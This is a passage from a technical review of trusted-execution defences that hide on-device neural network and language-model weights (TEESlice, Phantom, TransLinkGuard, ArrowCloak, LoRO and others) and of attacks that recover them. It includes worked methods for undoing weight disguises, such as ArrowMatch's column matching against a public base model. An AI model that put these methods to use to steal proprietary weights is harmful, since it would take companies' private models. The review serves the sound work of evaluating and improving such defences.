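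Every victim model in the benchmark started from a public model, and the attacker had a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture. This setup became a standard way to test later defences. *TensorShield* (2025), for example, lets its attacker start from a public model with the victim's architecture and compares the results with full shielding.

Some of the attacks depend on the public model more than others. Against DarkneTZ, the attacker already has every layer but the last, and has to relearn that one anyway because the public model's last layer was trained for different classes. The attack would probably work nearly as well on a network the company had trained from scratch. Against Serdab and SOTER, the public model provides whole layers that the attacker would otherwise have to learn from a few hundred images. Against ShadowNet, it provides the order of the filters. A company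 with a private base model might therefore be safer with some of these defences than the benchmark suggests, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure by how much.

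## Separating private weights before training, 2023–2025

Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative, TEESlice, in which a company decides which weights to hide before it trains on private data. The company freezes the public base model's weights, leaves most of that network outside the enclave and keeps the small private parts, called slices, inside. An attacker who copies the exposed weights gets only weights that were already public.

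Any leak must therefore come from the numbers passed between the enclave and the GPU, the arrangement of the slices, or the model's outputs.

### How TEESlice makes its slices

Zhang and colleagues call the frozen public network the backbone. They used ResNet18 as the backbone in all their image tests, even when the company's original model was AlexNet or VGG16. A slice takes the output of one backbone layer and contributes to the input of a later one. It is about one-eighteenth the size of the backbone layer it connects to. Training begins with a slice between every pair of layers less than three apart.

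Each slice has an importance factor α, which training adjusts together with the slice's weights. The network multiplies the slice's output by α, so a slice whose α is close to zero has almost no effect. Training penalises complexity as well as wrong answers, which lowers α for slices the network does not need. Zhang and colleagues adapted this approach from NetTailor, a training method that did not involve enclaves.

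The full set of slices is too large for an enclave, so the company prunes it:

1. Remove every slice whose α is below 0.05.
2. Measure the accuracy of the whole model.
3. If the accuracy is above the allowed minimum, save the model and remove the few slices with the smallest α. Otherwise, remove nothing.
4. Train the remaining slices further and return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

The sliced model must keep at least 99% of the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model. If the ordinary model is right 80% of the time, pruning can continue while the sliced model is right more than 79.2%of the time. Pruning never moves a private weight outside TrustZone, so the company does not have to attack its own model at each step, as it would when searching for a safe way to split an already trained network.

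### The masks depend on precomputed secrets

When the app runs, the GPU computes the backbone's linear layers, while the enclave runs the slices and the non-linear operations. The backbone's weights are public, but its activations are not, because they include the output of the slices. An attacker who could read a slice's inputs and outputs could use them to train a copy of it.

TEESlice therefore masks activations as Slalom does, after rounding them to 8 bits, and can check the GPU's arithmetic with Freivalds' test.

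As in Slalom, the enclave needs the linear layer's output for each mask in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the company could compute these outputs, or that the enclave could compute them while the app is idle. Their speed measurements do not include this work.

The attacker already knows the backbone's weights, so the masks are the only secret protecting the activations. Reusing the masks would leave the system open to the kind of attack that Saini and colleagues later carried out on other systems.

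### What TEESlice achieved

Across the 12 image cases in the benchmark, theft was on average 1.23 times as accurate as against full shielding, compared with at least 3.76 times for the older defences. Membership inference was right 50% of the time in every case, the same as guessing. The enclave did 4.95% of the computation on average. These are the results for ResNet18, where the original model and the backbone have the same architecture:

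| Task | Original model's accuracy | TEESlice model's accuracy | Thief's accuracy, TEESlice | Thief's accuracy, full shielding | Computation in enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.47% | 93.65% | 31.40% | 19.88% | 3.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.94% | 76.79% | 10.90% | 15.41% | 5.33% |
| STL10 | 87.51% | 86.22% | 29.19% | 21.66% | 3.80% |
| UTKFace | 86.97% | 88.24% | 51.95% | 45.41% | 4.58% |

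The thief did better than the fully shielded baseline in eight of the 12 cases and worse in four. Some of this difference is probably noise. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with different starting networks, two of the attacks on the ResNet18 models reached 25.63% and 17.33% on CIFAR-10, even though both appear to start from the same public ResNet18. A model built around a public backbone may also be easier to imitate for a thief who starts from it. In tests on CIFAR-100 with 50 to 30,000 queries, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding.

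The claim that TEESlice causes "no accuracy loss" also rests on a statistical test, which found no consistent difference across the eight ResNet18 and VGG16 cases. Individual models did lose accuracy, and three of the four ResNet18 models ended up below the 99% minimum that was supposed to control the pruning. In the AlexNet case, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 56.46% to 61.96%, but only because TEESlice replaced AlexNet with a model built on the stronger ResNet18.

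Zhang and colleagues say that TEESlice needs a tenth as much computation in the enclave as older designs to match full shielding. This holds for model theft, where the best alternative had to run 82.13% of the computation in the enclave. But for membership inference alone, shielding from the last layer backwards required 16.51%, about three times as much as TEESlice.

On a desktop computer with Intel SGX and an Nvidia graphics card, TEESlice was on average 18 times as fast as running the original model in the enclave. That average includes VGG16, which is about five times slower than ResNet18 inside the enclave, so some of the gain came from switching to a smaller network. For ResNet18, TEESlice was 6 to 8.5 times as fast. Running the backbone on the GPU took less than 3% of the total time, and the slices, the non-linear operations and moving data took the rest.

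The researchers did not time TEESlice on TrustZone. In the extended version of their study, Li and colleagues report that TEESlice used 32 to 64 MB of SGX memory, well above the 14 MiB available to DarkneTZ on its phone-type board.

### Extending the slices to transformers

The extended version covers 20 image cases. It reports a stealing ratio of 1.32, with 3.44% of the computation in the enclave. On the language model BART, the thief averaged 55.49% against TEESlice and 56.05% against full shielding.

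Li and colleagues also adapt TEESlice to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their slices are the matrices added by LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and trains two narrow matrices beside it. For a matrix with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the two narrow matrices together hold 6,144 weights, about 1% of the original's 589,824. Importance factors are hard to train in transformers, so the company instead prunes the slices whose weights have the smallest total absolute value.

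The masks do not work for attention, the operation that compares the words or image patches in an input with one another. Attention multiplies activations by other activations, called queries q and keys k. If the enclave masks both, the GPU returns

(q + r₁)(k + r₂) = qk + qr₂ + r₁k + r₁r₂

The enclave can prepare only r₁r₂ in advance. With q = 3, k = 4, r₁ = 10 and r₂ = 20, the GPU returns 312, and the enclave has to subtract 60, 40 and 200 to get 12. The first two depend on the input, and each takes as much work as calculating qk directly.

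Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention operations with a linear version that multiplies activations by fixed weights, which the enclave can mask. They acknowledge that replacing all of them would greatly reduce accuracy, so they use training to select which ones to replace. But the company would also train the new fixed weights at this stage and then send them to the GPU. Training them on private data would violate the principle behind TEESlice.

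Their experiments do not settle whether this works for language models. They tested the LoRA slices on four vision transformers, which classify images, and did not attack them. They report that 0.089% of the computation was in the enclave, but this counts only the slices, so any attention multiplication that stays in the enclave would add to it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *AegisGuard*, that keeping every LoRA slice in the enclave causes too much communication. They chose to shield only the sensitive slices, which again leaves some privately trained weights outside the enclave. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) presents a server design that avoids this split by running the LoRA weights and the base model together in one enclave.

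### A second network inside the enclave

Another group of designs leaves privately trained weights outside TrustZone but tries to make them perform badly on their own. In *MirrorNet*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) showed that hiding only the last layer is not enough. They removed the last layer of a LeNet-5 network trained on CIFAR-10 and restored its original accuracy with 1% of the data and no public base model.

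MirrorNet pairs an exposed network with a much smaller companion in TrustZone and trains both together from scratch. After each exposed layer, the normal world sends one to four channels of its output to the enclave, where the companion combines them with its own results. At the end, the enclave adds the two networks' scores and returns only a label. No intermediate results leave the enclave, so MirrorNet doesn't need masks.

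*TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) keeps this one-way flow but starts from a trained model. It copies the model's architecture into the enclave as a hidden branch and trains it together with the exposed original, moving some of what the original learned into the hidden branch. It then repeatedly removes 10% of the channels and retrains. Finally, it restores the exposed branch to its state before the last round of pruning, so that its layout does not reveal the hidden branch's exact layout.

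These are the accuracies of the complete models and of their exposed parts used alone, with MirrorNet sending four channels:

| Design and network | Task | Complete model | Exposed part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorNet, VGG-7 | CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 73.3% |
| MirrorNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 86.1% |
| TBNet, VGG18 | CIFAR-10 | 90.72% | 69.80% |
| TBNet, ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 91.68% | 10.00% |
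| TBNet, VGG18 | CIFAR-100 | 68.37% | 42.64% |
| TBNet, ResNet20 | CIFAR-100 | 69.49% | 20.29% |

MirrorNet added less than 1% to the running time of its VGG networks on a Raspberry Pi 3. But larger networks depended less on the companion. With one channel, the exposed part of VGG-16 was 94.3% accurate by itself. The MirrorNet paper counts an attack as a failure if the thief has to train from scratch. A thief who already has a network with 86% accuracy does not have to, and the paper does not test how much fine-tuning would improve that network.

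The TBNet paper does test fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the exposed VGG18 branch on all the CIFAR-100 training data raised its accuracy to 65.59%, less than three points below the complete model. An attacker with all that data could train a network without stealing anything, so results with less data are more relevant. The paper tests as little as 1% of the data but does not include a fully shielded baseline, so the value of the exposed weights is unclear.

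TBNet used up to 2.45 times less secure memory than running the original model in the enclave and was up to 1.22 times as fast. The hidden branch, retrained without the exposed one, reached 87.57% and 89.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, two to three points below the complete TBNet models. A company willing to accept that loss could run this smaller network entirely in the enclave.

### Hiding real layers among decoys

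*Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds decoy layers that corrupt the output. It first finds the positions where a decoy most hinders fine-tuning. A search program then chooses the decoys' sizes, and training adjusts them to cause as many errors as possible. The GPU runs both the real and decoy layers, while the enclave holds a key that identifies the real results. *Phantom* also masks activations using precomputed values.

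Preparing each model took 18 to 38 hours on a workstation GPU. Bai and colleagues then timed a version of ResNet18 on two generations of SGX, in milliseconds per batch of 100 images:

| Set-up | Newer SGX | Older SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the GPU, unprotected | 2.51 | 4.65 |
| Phantom, decoys at three layers | 11.33 | 196.12 |
| TEESlice | 17.42 | 341.95 |
| Everything in the enclave | 34.27 | 492.7 |
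| Phantom, decoys throughout | 37.11 | 543.05 |

TEESlice was 1.4 times as fast as full shielding on the older SGX, far below the 6 to 8.5 times that Zhang's team measured. The network and batch size may explain part of the difference. On the newer SGX, moving data took more than half the running time for both TEESlice and Phantom.

The security results look excellent. After fine-tuning with 10% of the training data, a thief's copy of the three-layer version averaged about 9% accuracy, while a network trained from random weights on the same data averaged 51.32%. In a separate theft test with 30,000 queries, the thief averaged 6.99%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

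These scores are too low to be a fair measure of the defence. A thief can always ignore the exposed weights and train a public model on the app's answers, so no partial defence can keep a competent thief's score below the baseline for a fully shielded model. Many of the fine-tuned copies scored exactly 10% on tasks with ten classes, which suggests that the decoys had stopped the network from learning at all. A thief who noticed this would try removing layers.

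Bai and colleagues allow up to six added blocks at each of three positions. A thief could try keeping or dropping each block, which gives at most 262,144 combinations, and a few labelled images would be enough to check each one. A public base model could also help identify the real layers. The researchers tested neither approach. They write in one place that the GPU receives only masked weights, but their procedure masks activations, and their fine-tuning attack assumes that the thief has the disguised model.

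### Where a public backbone falls short

Bai and colleagues also fine-tuned TEESlice's public backbone with 10% of the private training data. Its accuracy averaged 74% to 79%, depending on the training settings. They count this as a failure of TEESlice, but the test does not show a leak, because a thief could download the same backbone even if the whole model were shielded. The results suggest that private training sometimes adds little worth stealing. On STL10, the thief's ResNet18 reached 90.71%, higher than the 86.22% that Zhang and colleagues reported for their protected model.

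They make a clearer mistake in comparing exposed accuracies, where they list TEESlice's backbone at 95.47% on CIFAR-10 before any attack. That is the accuracy of Zhang's ordinary fine-tuned ResNet18. TEESlice's exposed backbone has never been trained on the private task.

TEESlice works best when the private task resembles what the backbone already does. The frozen backbone supplies only features it learned from public data, so the slices must learn the rest. On CIFAR-100, replacing a ResNet34 model with a TEESlice model lowered accuracy from 81.00% to 76.53%. All the image tests used everyday objects or faces. A task further from the public data, such as reading medical scans, might need slices too large for the secure memory a phone can spare.

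The company also has to train again, because it cannot extract slices from a finished model. Zhang and colleagues kept the total training time the same as for the original model, but a company that licensed its model from a supplier may not have the training data. *TensorShield* avoids splitting the model before training by identifying critical groups of weights and shielding only those. It reports that this fully defends against both theft and membership inference, which conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that private information spreads through all the trained weights.

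A company that trained its entire network on private data has no suitable backbone to expose. It could rebuild the model around a public backbone, but the slices would then have to replace much of what the original model learned. Bai and colleagues give this as a reason for using Phantom, although every victim model in their tests started from a public model. If a developer's main asset is the base model, the slices would protect only the later fine-tuning, so the developer has to shield the whole model or disguise the weights it exposes.

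## Disguising language-model weights and matching their directions, 2024–2025

In 2024 and 2025, designers protecting language models mostly disguised the weights instead of choosing which layers to hide. They reordered the weights, rescaled them or added something to them, all changes that an enclave can undo with little computation. In August 2025, Wang, Dong and colleagues showed in *Game of Arrows* that an attacker with the public base model can undo reordering and rescaling almost perfectly. They and another group then proposed disguises that change the weights more thoroughly.

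### Why transformers are hard to split

A transformer is a stack of blocks with the same layout. The attention part of each block has four weight matrices. Three turn the activations into queries, keys and values, and the fourth combines the results. The feed-forward part has two more matrices with a simple function such as ReLU between them. In BERT-Base, a text model that represents each token with 768 numbers, the matrices in one block hold about 7.1 million weights, and the rest of the block holds about 10,000.

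Multiplying by these matrices takes about 66% of a transformer's computation, according to Wang, Dong and colleagues. Attention's own multiplications take another 25%, and the remaining operations take less than 8%.

Hiding a few blocks therefore protects only a small share of the weights. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) adapted the older defences to transformers and tested them on five models, including LLaMA2-7B. Its version of DarkneTZ, which shields the last block, put about 3% of LLaMA2-7B's computation in the enclave. Across all five models, a thief's model was on average 1.73 times as accurate under this defence as under full shielding, compared with 2.50 times with no protection.

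A disguise can cover every matrix if removing the disguise takes close to n operations, rather than n², for a matrix with n inputs and n outputs.

### A secret order for each block

TransLinkGuard shuffles the rows of the matrices that receive a block's activations. The GPU computes the right answer only if the activations are shuffled in the same way. For example, if W = [[1,2],[3,4]] and x = [2,1], then xW = [5,8]. Swapping the rows of W gives W′ = [[3,4],[1,2]]. Multiplying the original x by W′ gives the wrong answer, [7,10], but multiplying the swapped input [1,2] by W′ gives [5,8].

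Every block has its own secret order, and the enclave converts activations from one order to the next:

1. The GPU runs the attention part and the first feed-forward matrix on activations that are already in the current block's order.
2. The enclave adds a fresh mask m to the result, shuffles it and sends it back.
3. The GPU multiplies it by the second feed-forward matrix, V, whose rows follow the same shuffle. The product contains an extra term, mV.
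4. The enclave subtracts mV, which it has in advance as in Slalom, finishes the block's remaining operations and puts the output into the next block's order.

The mask and the shuffle hide each other. Without the mask, an observer could work out the shuffled order by comparing the numbers entering and leaving the enclave.

Attention runs on the GPU with unmasked queries and keys, because the shuffles of the input and the weights have already cancelled out. This avoids the overhead of TEESlice's attempt to mask attention. The design also keeps the first block's order unshuffled so that the block can accept ordinary input, which leaves its attention matrices undisguised.

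Li, Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot feasibly guess a block's order, because a list of d numbers has d! possible orders and d is 4,096 in LLaMA. Like the count of possible originals for ShadowNet, this number matters only if the attacker cannot tell likely orders from unlikely ones.

In their tests, a thief with less than 1% of the training data was on average 1.01 times as accurate as one facing full shielding. But this thief copied the shuffled weights unchanged and trained from them. A more informed attacker kept most of the network and retrained the second feed-forward matrix to replace the step that depends on the enclave. On SST-2, a task that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, this attacker reached 78.12% accuracy with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, compared with 75.80% under full shielding. Neither attacker tried to use a public model to recover the weights'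 original order.

TransLinkGuard left less than 0.1% of the computation in the enclave. Li, Xie and colleagues did not time it on a device, where moving activations into the enclave twice per block could take longer than the arithmetic.

### One order for the whole model

Much of the same group later tried to remove most of that traffic with *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024). They calculated the overhead of a scheme like ShadowNet, which moves data into and out of the enclave around every linear layer. LLaMA3-8B has 224 such layers, so each generated token would need 448 transfers. At about 3 MB per transfer for a 128-token context, those transfers would total 1.3 GB per token and take roughly 1.3 seconds at TrustZone's transfer rate.

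This estimate fits prompt processing better than the generation that follows. Language models normally store their results for earlier tokens, so generating each new token would require less than a hundredth of that data, but still all 448 transfers, each with its own delay.

CoreGuard uses the same secret order in every protected block. It shuffles the rows of the matrices that receive activations and the columns of those that produce the output. If π is the shuffle and πᵀ reverses it, a block that receives xπ computes

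(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

and its output matrices then put the result back into the order π. Normalisation, which rescales a list using its average and spread, works in any order. The enclave therefore shuffles the activations once, before the first protected block, and the GPU runs all the later blocks by itself. As in TransLinkGuard, a one-time mask covers this step.

The saving creates a single point of failure, since an attacker who recovers the order from any one matrix can unlock all the others.

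Li, Luo and colleagues also aimed to prevent a different kind of theft, in which the thief has plenty of labelled data and uses it to adapt a model's general abilities to a new task. Their examples are BloombergGPT, for finance, and Med-PaLM 2, for medicine, which have few comparable public models.

### Hiding the scale of the weights

Phones often store weights as small integers to save memory, a method called quantisation. The weights [0.2, 0.4], for example, become the integers [2,4] and a scale of 0.1. TSQP, which Yu Sun, Gaojian Xiong and colleagues presented in 2025, uses this scale as its secret. The GPU holds the integers, and the enclave holds the scale s:

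W′ = W/s, so xW = s(xW′)

With x = [1,1], the GPU returns 6, and the enclave multiplies it by 0.1 to get 0.6. Wang, Shi and colleagues, who designed TZ-LLM, cite TSQP for the claim that earlier partial defences do not work with quantised models. TSQP applies the rounding during training.

Restoring the result takes one multiplication per output, but the enclave still performs the non-linear operations. *Amulet* (2025) compares its own design with TSQP layer by layer on AlexNet and finds that TSQP loses time moving activations into the enclave for these operations.

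A single scale would be easy to guess from a public model, so TSQP also changes the weights through training that penalises both wrong answers and similarity to the public base model. The company has to balance the two penalties, because a model that differs too much from its base becomes less accurate.

### Pairing columns by direction

A column of a weight matrix is a list of numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow with a length and a direction. Multiplying the column by a positive number changes only its length, and moving it to another place in the matrix changes neither. Wang, Dong and colleagues based their attack, ArrowMatch, on these properties and on the fact that fine-tuning hardly changes the columns' directions.

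They measured directions with cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. The cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

Across three models and four datasets, the average distance between a fine-tuned column and the public column it came from was 0.0006, an angle of about 2 degrees. The next-closest public column was 0.80 away, or about 78 degrees, and a random one was almost at a right angle. An attacker who looks for the nearest public column is therefore very unlikely to pick the wrong one.

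Suppose the public columns are [3,4] and [4,−3], and fine-tuning changes them to [3.1,3.9] and [4,−3.1]. The company multiplies them by 2 and 5 and swaps them, so the GPU holds [20,−15.5] and [6.2,7.8]. The attacker calculates the similarities:

| Disguised column | Similarity to [3,4] | Similarity to [4,−3] |
|---|---|---|
| [20, −15.5] | −0.016 | 0.9999 |
| [6.2, 7.8] | 0.9996 | 0.028 |

The attacker can now see which columns were swapped. To estimate the scale, the attacker divides the length of the public column by the length of its disguised match. For [6.2,7.8] this gives 5/9.96, or 0.502, while the true value is 0.5. Multiplying the disguised column by 0.502 gives [3.11,3.91], close to the private column [3.1,3.9]. The attacker repeats this for every matrix, then briefly trains the assembled model on a small labelled dataset to correct the remaining errors.

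The attacker uses the public model to work out where each column belongs and roughly how long it should be. The directions come from the stolen weights, so they include the changes from the company's private training. The same method works on rows, so it also applies to the matrices whose rows TransLinkGuard shuffles.

### What ArrowMatch recovered

Wang, Dong and colleagues tested the attack on BERT-Base, GPT2-Base, the larger GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and ViT-Base, a transformer that classifies images. They used three image datasets and four text datasets, for 12 combinations of model and task, only one of which included GPT2-XL. The attacker had less than 1% of the training data.

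They rebuilt five schemes: SOTER, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard, TSQP and Tempo, a 2024 scheme designed for cloud training that combines scaling with shuffling. They left out CoreGuard because it uses the same disguise as TransLinkGuard. They also left out GroupCover, which mixes columns together, because it requires much more work in the enclave. The table gives the thief's accuracy relative to the fully shielded baseline, averaged over the 12 cases.

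| Scheme | Training from the disguised weights as they are | ArrowMatch |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| TSQP | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| TransLinkGuard | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Tempo | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| ShadowNet | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| No protection | – | 1.70 |

Designers had believed in these schemes because a thief who trains directly from the disguised weights does worse than one with no stolen weights, as the middle column shows. With ArrowMatch, the average was 1.67, almost the same as for stealing an unprotected model.

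ArrowMatch put at least 99.98% of the columns in the right place and recovered their lengths to within 2%. On ViT-Base with CIFAR-100, the copy taken from TransLinkGuard was 89.89% accurate, compared with 92.76% for the unprotected model and 44.08% under full shielding.

TSQP resisted the attack slightly better than the others. On one language task with GPT2-Base, the copy reached 73.29%, about eight points below the unprotected model. Wang, Dong and colleagues searched for the training settings that best separated the private weights from the public ones, but could not separate them enough without losing accuracy. SOTER kept 20% of the weights in the enclave, which also made little difference.

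The recovery rates are better evidence than the ratios, because the fully shielded baseline looks low. GPT2-Base scored 48.85% on SST-2, where guessing would give about 50%. A thief with the public GPT-2 and several hundred labelled reviews should do better without any stolen weights. A stronger baseline would lower all the ratios but would not change the finding that ArrowMatch recovers nearly everything the disguises were meant to hide.

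The attack also works when a company fine-tunes with LoRA. In tests on three models, it reached 1.66 to 1.70 times the baseline against the same five schemes, compared with 1.75 for an unprotected model.

### Turning the columns with a shared vector

Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, that changes the directions too. It first forms a secret vector v by adding up all the columns of W, each multiplied by its own secret number. It then scales each column and adds a secret multiple of v:

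w′(i) = p(i) w(i) + q(i) v

Finally, it shuffles the columns. Written for the whole matrix, the disguise is

W′ = (W D₁ + v qᵀ) P

where D₁ holds the scale factors p(i), qᵀ is the row of multiples q(i), and P is the shuffle.

The enclave can undo this cheaply because the same v appears in every column. It calculates xv, a single number for each token, and uses it to correct all the outputs:

xw(i) = (xw′(i) − q(i) xv) / p(i)

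Take W = [[1,2],[3,4]] and x = [1,1] again, for which the correct output is [4,6]. Multiplying the first column by 2 and the second by −2 and adding them gives v = [−2,−2]. With p = (2,3) and q = (2,4), the disguised columns are

2 × [1,3] + 2 × [−2,−2] = [−2,2]

3 × [2,4] + 4 × [−2,−2] = [−2,4]

These point 63 and 53 degrees away from the originals. With the two swapped, the GPU returns [2,0]. The enclave swaps the numbers back to [0,2] and calculates xv = −4. It subtracts 2 × (−4) and 4 × (−4) to get [8,18], then divides by 2 and 3 to recover [4,6].

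For a matrix with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, computing xv takes 768 multiplications per token, and the remaining corrections take one multiplication and one division per output. The GPU does 589,824 multiplications per token.

ArrowCloak protects attention in a similar way. It builds the mask on the keys from multiples of one secret vector, instead of using full masks like TEESlice's. The enclave then only has to multiply each query by that vector, and the same applies with queries and keys swapped.

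### The claimed link to Learning with Errors

Wang, Dong and colleagues support ArrowCloak's security with an appeal to Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies several modern encryption schemes. An LWE attacker knows two matrices, A and B, that satisfy

B = AS + E

where S is secret and E is random noise. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number. Without the noise, finding S would be ordinary algebra. With it, no efficient method is known.

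The paper puts ArrowCloak in this form by taking the public weights as B, the disguised weights as A, the operation that undoes the disguise as S, and the difference between the public and private weights as E. It reports that these differences roughly follow a bell curve, as LWE noise should, and that their spread exceeds the required minimum of about 55.

The argument has a serious gap. It shows that someone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak, but a security proof would have to show the reverse, that anyone who broke ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. The spread of the noise is also weak evidence, because it grows with the power of two by which the researchers multiply all the weights before rounding them to integers.

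ArrowCloak's secret has far fewer unknowns than LWE normally assumes. A random 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 unknown entries, while ArrowCloak's secret consists of 2,304 numbers and a shuffle. In 2026, Liu and colleagues found a shortcut for attackers that uses this structure.

### How ArrowCloak performed

ArrowMatch did much worse against the new disguise. The thief's accuracy averaged 1.10 times the fully shielded baseline, compared with 1.65 times against the strongest earlier scheme in each case. Wang, Dong and colleagues call this 6.5 times better, comparing the amounts above the baseline (0.65 and 0.10). The ratio was 1.01 in the LoRA tests.

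In some cases, however, the thief did better than under full shielding, reaching 68.53% rather than 51.92% on CIFAR-10, and 73.51% rather than 55.28% with BERT-Base on SST-2. The average cosine distance between matching disguised and public columns rose to about 0.90, close to the 1.00 expected of random columns.

These tests show that ArrowCloak stops ArrowMatch, an attack designed for disguises that leave directions unchanged. They do not measure what an attacker could do by first looking for v.

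The researchers timed ArrowCloak on a desktop computer with Intel SGX and an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card. The table gives milliseconds per input. Slalom, which does not protect the weights, shows how much of the time comes from splitting the work alone.

| Design | ViT-Base | GPT2-Base | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the enclave | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |
| ArrowCloak | 324 | 725 | 6,394 |
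| ShadowNet | 305 | 670 | 6,042 |
| TSQP | 230 | 493 | 4,382 |
| Slalom | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |

ArrowCloak was on average 2.83 times as fast as full shielding, and its advantage grew with model size. It took 46% longer than Slalom. Restoring the results in the enclave took 41% of the running time, more than twice as much as the GPU's multiplications. There are no TrustZone timings, and a phone might divide the time differently.

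### A low-rank mask for every weight

Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LoRO*, attacked the same family of disguises with a different method. Several of them had also worked on TSQP. Their attack, Model Stealing with Prior, compares statistics of the disguised model with those of the public one and treats each kind of disguise separately:

- For shuffled weights, it builds a table of similarities between the two models. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing, to recover the order.
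- For scaled weights, it compares variances. If SOTER has multiplied a layer by 5, the variance of its weights is 25 times as large, so the attacker takes the square root of the ratio.
- For schemes that alter only a few weights, it uses a small dataset to find weights with unusual gradients and retrains those.

Xiong and colleagues concluded that a disguise has to change every weight. A full random mask would do this, but removing it would take too much work, and the masks for a model with 7 billion parameters would occupy several gigabytes.

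LoRO builds the mask from two narrow matrices, A and B, each with n rows and only r columns:

W′ = W + ABᵀ

The product ABᵀ is as large as W and changes all its entries, but it has low rank, which means that every column is a mixture of the same r columns of A. ArrowCloak's vqᵀ is the simplest case, with r = 1. The enclave removes the mask without ever forming the full product:

xW = xW′ − (xA)Bᵀ

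In the small example, let A have the single column [1,2] and B the single column [3,1]. Then ABᵀ = [[3,1],[6,2]] and W′ = [[4,3],[9,6]]. For x = [1,1], the GPU returns [13,9]. The enclave calculates xA = 3, multiplies it by [3,1] to get [9,3], and subtracts that from the GPU's result to recover [4,6]. For a 768-by-768 matrix and r = 2, removing the mask takes 3,072 multiplications per token, 1/192 as many as the GPU does.

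Xiong and colleagues also reuse a few of these narrow matrices to build the masks for all layers. They report that this cuts secure memory use from gigabytes to tens of megabytes, which avoids swapping. But the masks for different layers then share secrets, and Zhou and colleagues broke LoRO in 2026.

In the LoRO experiments, the thief's accuracy against LoRO was 0.94 times the fully shielded baseline, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier schemes. As with Phantom, a score below the baseline does not mean that LoRO is safer than full shielding. The 3.37 is not directly comparable with ArrowMatch's 1.67, which comes from a separate experiment with its own baseline.

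Xiong and colleagues report that LoRO takes 1.49 times as long as normal to run, compared with 112 times for running the whole model in the enclave. They tested it on both TrustZone and SGX. The company does not have to retrain the model, and removing the mask leaves its accuracy unchanged.

### The need for a public relative

ArrowMatch and Model Stealing with Prior both assume that the company fine-tuned a public model that the attacker can identify. Without that model, the attacker has nothing to match the shuffled columns against and no reference for their lengths. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler disguises may still work for a model trained from scratch.

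CoreGuard's examples, specialised models for finance and medicine, come closest to that case. But the researchers who tested these disguises did not measure how well the disguises protect such a model against an attacker who looks for other patterns.

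## Recovering weights from reused noise and shared masks, 2026

An enclave can undo a disguise with little computation only if it builds the disguise from a small amount of secret material. ArrowCloak adds multiples of one vector to every column, and LoRO builds its masks from a few narrow matrices. In 2026, three research groups showed that building disguises this way leaves patterns in the numbers the GPU receives. Saini and colleagues, at Rutgers University, studied enclaves that make their noise by combining a few stored vectors. Liu and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and MIT, removed ArrowCloak's shared vector. Zhou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, compared several disguised versions of the same weights.

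### Why an enclave might reuse its noise

TransLinkGuard's enclave adds a mask m to some activations and shuffles them before the GPU multiplies them by a weight matrix W. The enclave then has to subtract mW from the result. Saini and colleagues asked how an enclave could obtain mW quickly enough for a large language model.

It could draw a fresh mask for every token and do the multiplication itself. But in LLaMA-3 8B this matrix has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and takes up 224 MB at 32 bits per weight. The multiplication took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token for all 32 layers.

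The shortcut is to store K noise vectors, n₁ to n_K, together with their products n₁W to n_KW. For each token, the enclave picks random numbers α₁ to α_K and mixes both sets in the same proportions:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W)

The second line follows from the first because multiplication by W is linear. With K = 10, the stored vectors take up 0.7 MB per layer, and mixing them takes 0.23 milliseconds. On a server with Intel SGX and an Nvidia A100 graphics card, the first word of output for a 128-token prompt took 3.61 seconds with stored noise and 187 seconds with fresh noise. The test program used a single processor thread, so a better program might narrow the gap.

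Li and colleagues, who introduced TransLinkGuard, describe m as a one-time mask and propose calculating mW in advance, as Tramèr and Boneh do for Slalom's single-use masks. They do not specify stored noise. Saini and colleagues inferred that the noise would come from a small reusable set, arguing that schemes of this kind "would require such a design to scale efficiently", so they describe their target as a TransLinkGuard-like system. Their timings compare stored noise with noise calculated during the run and leave out single-use masks prepared beforehand.

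The inference is still plausible. Each token needs its own 4,096-number result in each of 32 layers, or about 0.5 MB, so 1,000 tokens would need about 520 MB. At 70 milliseconds per layer for each token, the enclave would need about 37 minutes of idle time to prepare these results. A developer could easily choose to reuse noise to save that memory and time. The attack therefore threatens a likely way of building TransLinkGuard but does not break the design as published.

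### Noise that stays in a few directions

A small example with one stored vector shows why reuse is dangerous. Suppose that after the enclave's secret shuffle this vector is [1,2,3]. Every mask is then a multiple of [1,2,3], and two combinations of the three numbers are zero for all such multiples:

2 × first − second

3 × first − third

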